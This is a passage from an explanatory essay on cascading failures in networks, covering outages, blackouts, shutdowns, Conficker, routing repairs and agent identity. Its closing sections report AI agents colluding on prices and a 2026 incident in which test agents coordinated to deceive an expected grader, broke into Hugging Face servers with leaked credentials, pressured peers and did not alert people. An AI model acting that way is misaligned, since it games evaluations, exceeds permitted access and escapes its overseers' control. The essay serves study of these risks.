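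Insured losses are so far below the $7 billion total partly because many policies pay nothing for the first eight to 12 hours. CyberCube put the severe disruption at about 18 hours, so a policy with a 12-hour waiting period would cover only six of them. CyberCube also found that most customers were inconvenienced but had other ways to work. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that financial firms in Taiwan confirmed some trades by fax, the kind of older method that Odlyzko expected to limit the damage.

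Deaths from a network failure are harder to count than financial losses. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, surgeries and community services in Britain's National Health Service. Hospitals cancelled some operations, and urgent referrals, including some for cancer, were lost or arrived late. A late referral might shorten a patient's life, but no one would record the death as caused by an email failure.

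The dollar figures understate how much the lasting damage varied. Microsoft found that no business messages were permanently lost, whereas NotPetya destroyed data for good. Physical damage can take even longer to repair. In March 2026, drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water used to fight the fires made the damage worse.

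### How loss models work

To estimate the cost of a failure that has not happened, a modeller can begin with one company. When an outage lasts longer than the company's backups, a simple version of the sum is:

loss = v × d × (T − b) × (1 − r)

- v is the value of what the company produces in a day.
- d is the share of that work that stops without the service.
- T is the length of the outage in days.
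- b is the number of days for which backups keep the work going.
- r is the share of the lost work that the company makes up later.

Suppose a company produces $1 million a day, and half of that depends on the service. Its backups last one day, and it can later make up 40 per cent of the production it loses. A five-day outage costs it $1 million × 0.5 × 4 × 0.6 = $1.2 million. A ten-day outage costs $2.7 million, more than twice as much, because the backups help only on the first day. The modeller adds up such losses for thousands of companies, then uses tables of who buys from whom to estimate the effect on their suppliers and customers.

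In *Cloud Down* (2018), the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that losing a leading American cloud provider for three to six days would cost businesses roughly $7 billion to $15 billion. The Microsoft outage cost roughly $7 billion in a day. This suggests that dependence has grown since 2018 or that the estimate was low, but it does not refute the model, because the two cases involve different services and places.

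Lloyd's published a much larger scenario in October 2023, in which attackers disable a major payments system. Working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, it compared world output over five years with and without the attack. The average loss over three versions of the scenario was $3.5 trillion, and the range was $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. World output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, or $525 trillion over five years if it stayed level. So:

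- average loss: 3.5 / 525 = 0.7 per cent of output
- worst version: 16 / 525 = 3 per cent of output

If the whole $16 trillion loss came in a single year, it would be about 15 per cent of that year's world output, a terrible depression. Losses from real outages are tiny by comparison. The world produces about $12 billion an hour, so the loss from the Microsoft outage equalled a little over half an hour of output.

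The scenario starts with an attack, but an accidental failure of the payments system lasting as long would do much the same economic damage. The scenario's main weakness as a guide to catastrophe is that it measures harm in money. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered in 2021, yet the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths over those two years. The price of a service can also badly understate how much people need it. Electricity and water make up only a few per cent of a rich country's output, but almost everything else stops without them.

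### Power that needs telephones, and telephones that need power

A much worse failure would probably have to involve the electricity supply. In practice, the joint collapse in the models of interdependent networks might happen like this:

1. A grid fails. Home routers stop at once, and mobile phone masts run on batteries, typically for a few hours.
2. Engineers begin a "black start". Most large power stations need electricity to start, so the engineers first use a few that do not, such as some hydroelectric plants. They then bring lines and customers back in small blocks, because supply and demand have to match at every step. Control rooms, power stations and crews must talk to one another throughout.
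3. If communications fail before the engineers finish, crews have to drive to substations to find out what is happening, and the restart slows down.
4. Hospitals, telephone exchanges and waterworks use up their diesel. Fuel depots need electricity to pump more, and drivers cannot pay by card.
5. Deliveries of food and medicine stop, including to the people who are repairing the grid.

Parts of this sequence have already happened. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 40 million Americans and 10 million Canadians. Faulty alarm software had left operators in an Ohio control room unaware that their lines were failing. Vedomosti's *Крупнейшие сбои и блокировки интернета в мире* (2026) records that more than 3,000 local networks lost Internet access, including some in organisations outside the blackout area, though the large American providers were barely affected. CBS News' *Epic tech fails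 now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate that the blackout cost nearly $10.7 billion in today's money. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, who study health and the environment, later compared death records and found about 90 more deaths than usual in New York City alone, far more than officials had counted at the time.

Backups can fail too. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main power to one of Google's London data centres. Haranas reports that a mistake in the controller's logic kept the backup equipment from restoring power promptly, and that services were down for about six hours, affecting banks, courts and hospitals.

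### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power just after 12:30 pm, Spanish time, on 28 April 2025. Investigators for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found a cascade of rising voltage. As power stations disconnected to protect their equipment, the voltage rose further and more of them disconnected.

Cloudflare measured Internet traffic falling by about 60 per cent in Spain and by half in Portugal as soon as the power failed. Within five hours, while engineers were still restarting the grid, it was down by about 80 per cent in Spain and 90 per cent in Portugal. The first drop probably came when home and office routers lost power, and the second when the batteries in phone masts ran out.

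The restart succeeded anyway. Grid operators have their own communication lines with longer-lasting backup, so they did not depend on the public network. Hydroelectric plants started without outside power, and France and Morocco supplied electricity across their borders. Portugal had its grid back around midnight and Spain at about four in the morning, some 16 hours after the failure. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost at €1.6 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the country's annual output. Press reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, several of them from generator fumes or candles.

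The blackout in Spain and Portugal supports the sceptics, but neighbours with working grids helped to end it. Grid operators would not have that help in a blackout across all of Europe.

### Longer failures

In *What Happens During a Blackout* (2011), the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment studied a hypothetical two-week blackout across several German states. It expected most landlines to fail immediately and mobile networks soon afterwards. Most filling stations would close, and hospitals would struggle within a day or so. It concluded that after a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential supplies. The Office based its analysis on what equipment needs, so it may have underestimated how well people improvise.

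Puerto Rico had a longer outage after Hurricane Maria, which knocked out the whole grid and about 95 per cent of mobile phone sites in September 2017. Some homes had no electricity for most of a year. The official death toll stood at 64 for months. Researchers at George Washington University then estimated 2,975 deaths above the usual number, and a Harvard-led survey estimated 4,645, with a margin of error of several thousand either way. The survey attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

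The middle figure is about 0.09 per cent of the island's 3.3 million people. The same rate across the world's 8.2 billion would mean more than 7 million deaths, which would be a global catastrophe. The comparison is very loose. A hurricane also wrecks houses and roads, which would make the figure too high for a network failure. But Puerto Rico had help from the mainland, and the lack of outside help in a worldwide failure would make the figure too low.

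Losing the Internet while the power stays on seems far less deadly. Some evidence comes from governments that have cut off their own citizens. Vedomosti reports that China cut off the Internet in its Xinjiang region for ten months from July 2009, along with text messages and international calls, and that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost its economy $90 million. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) shows traffic from Iran close to zero for most of the period from 8 to 27 January 2026. These shutdowns did harm, but none led to famine or a general collapse. They are an imperfect test, because a government that plans a shutdown can spare the systems it needs, and suppliers abroad still have a working network.

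### Why the evidence divides people

Someone with Odlyzko's outlook can point out that a day without email for much of the business world reduced output by half an hour's worth, that a region went ten months without the Internet, and that engineers restarted Spain's power grid overnight. People who share Hillis's fear can accept all of this, because they worry about a failure that outlasts the backups in many countries at once, which no recorded outage has done.

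A blackout cannot spread through the wires from Europe to North America, because the two have separate grids. A worldwide blackout would require many grids to fail for a shared reason, such as one faulty update to equipment that they all use. A faulty CrowdStrike update disabled millions of machines in many countries within an hour and a half. But grid operators use a variety of control systems, often on private networks, and they tend to install updates slowly. A worldwide blackout therefore looks unlikely, provided that grids are as varied and separate as their operators believe.

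Three kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement.

**Restart times without the Internet.** From the end of 2026, Britain's standard requires its system operator to be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all of it within five days. The requirement doesn't show that the operator can do this. In 2017 American regulators reviewed how a group of utilities would restart without their computer control systems, and concluded that they could, but more slowly and with more people in the field. If operators in many countries showed that they could restart with private radios and stored fuel before their own backups ran out, the loop between power and communications would be much less of a concern. If they could not, Hillis's fear about food reaching cities would seem much more reasonable.

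Few of the customers elsewhere who lost service in the Amazon outage probably knew they depended on Virginia. Regulators could require power, water, fuel and payment companies to list every outside service they need to restart, and then ask the same of their suppliers. If this showed that grids on several continents depended on one service, it would be strong evidence for the pessimists. A thorough search that found no such service would be good evidence against them, though it would go out of date as companies changed suppliers.

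Full-scale exercises use real equipment, which exposes faults that a discussion around a table does not, such as a generator that will not start. In 2018 DARPA, the American military's research agency, had engineers restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, off New York, while another team attacked its computers. No government will switch off a whole country as a test, but it could disconnect a port, a hospital and the local fuel depot for a weekend, measure how long each kept working, and find out which of them relied on the others.

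## Whether anyone can stop or repair a system without an owner

An exercise can reveal that a port and its fuel depot depend on each other, but somebody then needs the authority to change that. The engineers who ended the ARPANET and Amazon failures had such authority, because one organisation ran every machine involved. Nobody has it over the whole Internet. How much this matters depends on what people need to do, since control over a network includes at least four separate powers:

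- switching off all or part of the network
- removing one harmful thing, such as a worm, and leaving the rest alone
- repairing a weakness that many machines share
- changing the rules that every network follows

### Switching off a country

Governments can quickly cut their own countries off from the Internet. On 27 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered a complete shutdown. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs it from public records of BGP announcements. At 8 p.m. Greenwich time, networks elsewhere had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. Soon after 10 p.m., about 2,500 of these routes disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 11.30 only 176 were left. One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange and the national bank, stayed connected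 for four more days. Most of the routes came back on 2 February in under half an hour.

Egypt's shutdown was easy because few Egyptian companies had international links, and nearly all the undersea cables led to one building that the state telephone company controlled. It had little effect on the rest of the Internet, where networks went on exchanging data. Egypt had fewer than one in 100 of the Internet's address blocks at the time.

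The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown cost $18 million a day, based on the blocked services making up 3 to 4 per cent of the economy (Associated Press, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*, 2011). This method seems to leave out businesses that used those services, so the true cost was probably higher. The shutdown didn't end the protests, and Dainotti and colleagues thought it might even have brought more people onto the streets. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

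Iran's second shutdown of 2026 began on 28 February, the day American and Israeli attacks started, and lasted much longer than the first. Cloudflare (2026) found that traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level and did not recover markedly until 26 May, 87 days later. Even then, traffic peaked at 40 per cent of the year's maximum, and more than 90 per cent of web requests came from Tehran. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) found that connections were still extremely slow in June.

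Egypt's networks had withdrawn their routes, but Iran's kept announcing most of theirs. Cloudflare inferred that the government was filtering traffic instead, perhaps by letting through only what was on an approved list. Filtering lets a government choose who stays online. Schneier on Security's *Why Tehran’s Two-Tiered Internet Is So Dangerous* (2026) describes Iran's "white SIM cards", phone lines for officials, security forces and approved journalists that bypass the filters. Such exemptions make a long shutdown easier on the state, though not on everyone else. According to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026), the government had acknowledged that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks of the shutdown, and that the economy was losing tens of millions of dollars a day.

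Internet shutdowns are now common. The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024, many of them local or partial. But Schneier on Security notes that a shutdown would be hard to enforce in the United States, whose network is much less centralised than those of the countries that shut down the Internet most easily.

Satellite Internet may weaken a state's power to disconnect people. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that Mohammad Hafez Hakami, Iran's deputy communications minister, warned on 30 September about Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite Internet service. Hakami said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the Internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity. Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran's internet-control playbook* (2026) adds that the service can still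 be jammed. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*, another official claimed that Iran had already disabled terminals in January. Even if Hakami is right, the company that runs the satellites could still disconnect people.

Cutting off a country's Internet may also stop harmful programs that wait for instructions without stopping those that already have them. During Egypt's shutdown, computers infected with the Conficker worm kept sending out packets to look for new computers to infect, and some reached a monitoring system in California. This was possible because withdrawing a route stops outsiders from sending data in, but does not always stop data from going out. Thousands of other hijacked computers around the world began a coordinated search for a particular service during the shutdown, but those in Egypt joined only after the connection returned,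 apparently because they could not receive orders until then.

Nobody can switch off the whole Internet with one order. If most governments somehow agreed to shut it down together, they would cause the outage that Hillis feared.

### Conficker

The campaign against Conficker shows how far volunteers can go in removing one harmful program. The worm appeared in November 2008 and entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a few weeks before. It joined them into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that one person or gang can command:

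1. Every day, each infected computer calculated the same list of 250 website names.
2. It then tried to contact those sites for new instructions.
3. The worm's author could calculate the list in advance, register any one of the names and leave instructions there.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the American government, describes how Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that register Internet names worked together against the Conficker worm. They calculated the same lists of names as the worm, and registered or blocked the names before its author could use them. The author replied with a new version that, from 1 April 2009, produced 50,000 names a day with more than 100 endings. The volunteers had less than three weeks to win cooperation in over 100 countries. Most of the national registries had no formal relationship with ICANN,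 the body that coordinates Internet names, and SecurityWeek reported that local laws sometimes hindered the effort.

The volunteers had to secure every name, while the author needed only one. But each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed name would have let the author reach about 1 per cent of the botnet that day. The volunteers did make small errors in March 2009, and the author used them to update part of the botnet, which then sold fake antivirus software to close to a million people. The botnet never carried out the attack on vital systems that many experts had feared.

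The volunteers had much less success cleaning the computers. Rodney Joffe, who chaired the group, told Infosecurity Magazine, "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died" (*Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*). In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, long after the attackers had abandoned them. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on Conficker. The infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP machines.

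Blocking the domain names that Conficker used to receive commands was enough to prevent most of the harm, because its author wanted to keep control of the worm. The same method would have done nothing against Slammer, which received no commands and reached most of its victims within minutes.

### Programs that their makers cannot withdraw

Some programmers give up control of their software, on purpose or by accident. In March 2000 two programmers at Nullsoft, an AOL subsidiary, released Gnutella, which let people search one another's computers for files. AOL made them take it down within a day or so, but many people already had copies, and outsiders soon worked out how it communicated and wrote compatible programs. Gnutella also had no central index that a court could order shut down. Napster, an older file-sharing service, kept its index of files on its own computers, and a court order was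 enough to stop it in 2001.

Blockchain programs can be even harder to remove. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep identical copies of, and some blockchains also run programs. Tornado Cash, which runs on the Ethereum blockchain, hides where money came from. Users pay in a fixed sum and later withdraw it to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up their ability to change its main programs.

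In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using Tornado Cash. It said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including money North Korean hackers had stolen. The ban made the service less convenient, and its use fell sharply. For a time, most new blocks of Ethereum transactions came through companies that left out anything involving Tornado Cash. But if four-fifths of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits an average of only five blocks, or about a minute at Ethereum's rate of one block every 12 seconds.

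Six users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the unalterable programs were not property the Treasury could sanction, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted one in 2024, and an American jury convicted another in 2025 on one of three charges. The convictions may deter other programmers, but they do not enable anyone to remove the program.

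### Repairs that take decades

In April 1997 a faulty router at a small American provider announced that it was the best route to much of the Internet, and traffic from all over the world flowed to it. BGP, the protocol networks use to share routes, had no way to check such a claim. Engineers eventually agreed on a partial repair, a system of signed address records called RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure), and registries began issuing certificates for it in 2011. By May 2024, 27 years after the accident, signed records covered half of all routes for the older kind of address.

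Adoption was slow partly because signing a record protects a network only if other networks check it, and checking achieves little if few networks have signed. Adoption sped up after AT&T and other very large carriers began to reject false announcements around 2019, which made signing worthwhile for other networks.

IPv6, a new version of the Internet Protocol, changes the rules themselves. The older version, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and engineers published the first standard for its replacement in 1995. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011, yet most people were still using IPv4 years later. The two versions cannot communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep running IPv4 as well.

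Suppose that running IPv6 costs a network 10 units a year and saves it 25 if every other network runs it too, or proportionally less if only some do. A network gains by switching only if more than 40 per cent of the others have switched. Each would gain 15 units a year if they all switched together, but none has a reason to go first. Networks also found that hundreds of devices could share one older IPv4 address, which made switching much less urgent.

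MCP and A2A, the protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to one another, have spread at a very different speed.

| Change | Available from | Adoption since then |
|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | December 1995 | Under 1% of Google's users at the start of 2012, about 10% at the start of 2016, about 30% in 2020, nearly half in 2025 |
| RPKI | January 2011 | Under a fifth of IPv4 routes at the start of 2019, half in May 2024 |
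| MCP | November 2024 | OpenAI, a rival of its maker, adopted it within four months. More than 10,000 public servers offered it after a year |
| A2A | April 2025 | More than 50 companies supported it at launch, and more than 100 within three months |

These figures measure different things, so they support the idea that change outpaces control less than they seem to. Ten thousand servers are a tiny part of the Internet, while half of Google's users are a large part of humanity, and a company can announce support for A2A without using it much. MCP was also easier to adopt because it works as soon as one program and one tool both have it, and nobody has to replace anything.

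Additions that benefit their first users can spread in months, while repairs that work only when most networks adopt them can take decades. Safety measures are often slow to spread, but not always. When the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in DNS in 2008, the main software makers prepared a repair in secret and all released it on the same day. The repair for congestion in the 1980s also spread without a central order. About four months after releasing MCP, its makers added a standard way to check an agent's permissions. That was quick, but people had already built servers without it.

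### Control through a few large companies

Older work on systems without a centre treats dispersal as a strength. In 1964 Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a network with about three links for every node could survive very heavy attacks. Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom argued in 2006 that attacking a leaderless group tends to make it more dispersed, as happened when file sharing moved from Napster to programs like Gnutella. If the same is true of the Internet as a whole, attempts to control it would mostly make it harder to control.

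Today's Internet fits that description only in part. ICANN, which Beckstrom went on to run, is about as close to a centre as the Internet has. The cables and routers have many owners, but one company, Verisign, runs the master list of names ending in .com, and many websites and services depend on Cloudflare or one of the three big cloud companies. These companies can act in minutes, while a treaty would take years. The early versions of Conficker used no more than eight name endings, so the volunteers needed help from only a few registries. Its author presumably spread the later version across more than 100 endings because that made it harder to block.

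One company's power has limits, however. Cloudflare stopped serving the message board 8chan in August 2019 after a mass shooting in El Paso. The site was mostly offline for about three months, then returned under a new name with help from other companies.

Concentration also makes it more likely that many websites will fail at once, often through the same systems that protect them. Cloudflare, which protects a fifth of all websites, sends all its machines an updated list of signs of unwanted bots every few minutes, because attackers change their methods quickly. In November 2025 that system delivered an oversized file that crashed the machines. Releasing each update to a few machines first would catch more faults, but in an emergency it would also leave the rest exposed for longer.

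A system can have centralised decisions without centralised equipment. The DNS root servers all publish the same agreed list, but 12 organisations run them on more than 1,000 machines around the world. If one organisation fails, the others continue. An error in the shared list could still affect them all, so this arrangement protects better against broken machines than against bad decisions.

### Proposals to identify AI agents

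Removing or repairing a harmful AI agent starts with finding out whose it is. A website normally receives only the address a request came from and a line of text giving the visiting program's name, and either can be misleading. Most older bots followed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that programs should leave alone. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, explain that agents can now control an ordinary browser in which the user is already logged in, which makes them hard to distinguish from the user.

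Under one technical proposal, Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes a key, the agent signs each request with a matching secret key, and the website checks the signature. A valid signature shows which company is responsible, but not which customer sent the agent or what it is trying to do.

Pattison and colleagues propose that an agent should declare its identity and purpose as well as provide a signature, and that a website should disclose how it treats agents. Under their proposal, anyone entitled to use a service could normally send an agent instead, and the website could restrict the agent only to prevent a concrete harm, by the least restrictive means available. They worry mainly about large platforms that block useful agents, often in secret. American courts have given platforms considerable power. In 2000 a court stopped a company's crawler that made up about 1.5 per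 cent of eBay's daily traffic, and a preliminary ruling in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity suggests that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

A rule that allows restrictions only for concrete harms works for an agent that steals passwords. It works less well for a thousand pharmacy agents that each place a reasonable order, because a supplier could not show that any one of them was doing harm. Pattison and colleagues accept that groups of agents may collude or cause cascades, but their three principles mainly concern one user, one agent and one platform.

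In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) address the group problem more directly. They distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. As agents move into open environments, responsibility for controls passes from the organisation that deployed them to shared frameworks and public infrastructure. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps.

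One objection to identity schemes is that criminals will leave their agents unsigned or sign them with stolen keys. Websites could refuse unsigned agents, but an agent that passes for a person does not need a signature. Identity schemes also share RPKI's adoption problem, because a website gains little from checking signatures until most honest agents have them, and a company gains little from signing its agents until websites check.

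There are also political objections. If every agent's identity led back to its user, websites and governments could track people's online activity far more closely. The companies that checked the signatures could become gatekeepers, and small developers might struggle to get their agents accepted. Iran's white SIM cards show how a government can use a system for recognising approved users to shut out everybody else. Privacy would be at less risk if the signature identified only the responsible company, which would have to name the customer if a court ordered it to, but the gatekeepers would keep their power.

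Identification would probably help most with careless owners, who have no reason to hide. Australia's government did not learn whose agent had entered the Medicare portal until OpenAI told it almost 12 weeks later. A signature in the portal's records could have identified the company on the first day if someone had been reading those records.

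## Whether making each machine safe makes the network safe

A signature that identifies an agent's owner is useful mainly because the owner can then correct the agent. Developers mostly test and correct agents one at a time, so they rely on the assumption that a network is safe if every agent in it passes its own safety test. The view that the danger lies in the machines themselves depends on this being roughly true, while people who fear connected agents think it is false.

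Making each machine safe makes the network safe when the machines do not affect one another, which is less common than it seems. A million safe kettles in separate kitchens can together strain the power grid, and British grid operators have to prepare for the surge in demand when football viewers all make tea at half-time.

Computer scientists who want to prove that a large program is correct often use a stricter rule, called assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part, they state what it assumes about the messages it receives and what it guarantees about the messages it sends. Roughly speaking, the whole is safe if two conditions hold:

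1. Each part keeps its guarantee as long as its assumptions are true.
2. The other parts' guarantees make those assumptions true.

A test of one part alone can check only the first condition.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published the official account that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

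At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows an index of 500 large American companies. The firm had set its program to sell 9 per cent of the number traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

That afternoon it did not. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

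A simplified equation shows how such a loop can run away:

S(next minute) = 0.09 × (B + kS)

S is the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, B is the number others trade for their own reasons, and k is the number of trades each sale sets off, counting the sale itself. If B is 10,000 and k is 1, sales settle at 989 contracts a minute. If k is 6, they settle at 1,957. If k is above about 11, sales keep growing until the order runs out.

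At 2.45 p.m. the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Its price then steadied and began to recover, but the trouble had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the shares' values moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The cause is still in dispute. The exchange's owner, CME Group, replied that the firm's order was only about 1.3 per cent of that day's trading in the contract. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with misleading others about demand by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. The authorities said he had contributed to the crash, though several economists doubted that his orders had made much difference.

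Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. This is the best evidence against inferring a network's safety from the safety of each machine, because programs that had been harmless all week helped to produce a crash without changing their behaviour.

Neither the program that sold at any price nor Sarao's orders could have caused such a fall in a market where everyone else traded slowly. A defender can reply that at least one part was faulty, since the program was badly designed and the orders were dishonest. But the automatic pause worked without anyone correcting the trading programs.

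### Experiments on groups of AI agents

The programs of 2010 mostly followed narrow rules, so AI agents might do better. But small errors can build up when agents only pass work along, as in Hammond and colleagues' chain of rewritten news articles. Other researchers have tested agents that respond to one another.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. In each round two agents chose a name from a list, and both scored if they matched. An agent could remember only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups soon settled on one name. Some names won much more often than others, even where an agent tested alone had no preference between them, so testing agents individually would have missed the bias.

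In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found an effect more harmful than a shared preference for a name. They first checked that a GPT-4 agent could set a sensible price as the only seller in a simulated market. When two such agents competed, they kept prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how far prices rose above that level.

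Connections can also reduce harm. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a simulated resource such as a fishing lake. They tested 15 models, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents harmed one another through the resource they shared, but they did worse when the researchers stopped them from talking to one another.

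In *A Criminology of Machines*, the criminologist Campedelli (2025) argues that interactions among agents can lead to unlawful results that nobody programmed. He distinguishes merely deviant behaviour from rule-breaking and from crime. In his terms, two agents that distort a market without breaking any law are only deviant, so a test that checks each agent for illegal acts would pass both. His paper is a call for research, however, and most experiments so far involve small groups in artificial games.

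### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger and less orderly. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records more than 2.8 million registered agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That averages about half a post and four comments per agent, so many agents had probably never posted.

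In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of the agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. An agent may therefore behave differently there than in a test before it joined. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of the upvotes, which suggests that one popular piece of bad advice could reach many agents.

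This could matter outside the site, because many of the agents also work as personal assistants or write code. But the data are hard to trust. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. The security firm Wiz, however, found an exposed database with millions of access keys and called Moltbook a network that "any human can control", in a report cited by *Form Without Function* (2026). *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the site's novelty and speed make its data hard to interpret. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents are socialising at all or only giving an "as-if performance".

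Either way, Moltbook has no control group. Nobody knows what the same agents would have done in the same month without it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case of agents acting together began as a test of single agents. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and included GPT-5.6 Sol, but the one mainly responsible was an internal research model of about the same size.

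Some of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. On 8 July an agent with one of these tasks left a note in an internal service that the agents shared, asking for ideas. Other agents found the note and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

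The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject any answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, but much of what the agents did next was an attempt to deceive the grader they expected.

A long-running agent took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others. The agents divided up the research and set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing one another's plans. Some agreed, occasionally under pressure, to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent that was reluctant to give up its remaining time received a message saying the result would "save hundreds" and asking it to "please honor commit".

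On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had exposed online. The agents were looking for clues about the grader in the company's systems. The next day one of them found a way to get private data out, and participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours. About 700 agents took part in all. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

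Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, although in late June its staff had seen agents using an improvised message board during a test and had advised that there was no need to stop it.

At least one agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another kept taking part but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

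### Unsafe agents or an unsafe group

The incident could mean that OpenAI's agents were unsafe and happened to find a channel. On 8 May, before the first known message between agents on the service, a single agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around its network restrictions. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for using improvised channels, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions) as of security.

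Work on individual agents also seems to help. In later experiments, OpenAI's models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence, and a reader there suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish their tasks and communicated because it helped. Agents working alone had also broken into real systems during 2026, including the Medicare portal and those of the companies in Anthropic's tests, so a break-in does not require a group.

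Alternatively, the group may have done what a single agent would not have done. OpenAI listed messages from other agents among the causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some of the work was also beyond any single agent. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the grader handles it. With the board, an agent could leave behind a program that reported back to the others, and at least one such report revealed part of the grader's command. METR thought that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones alone, but METR did not test this. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied, and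 METR could not tell how much the coordination had helped or distracted them.

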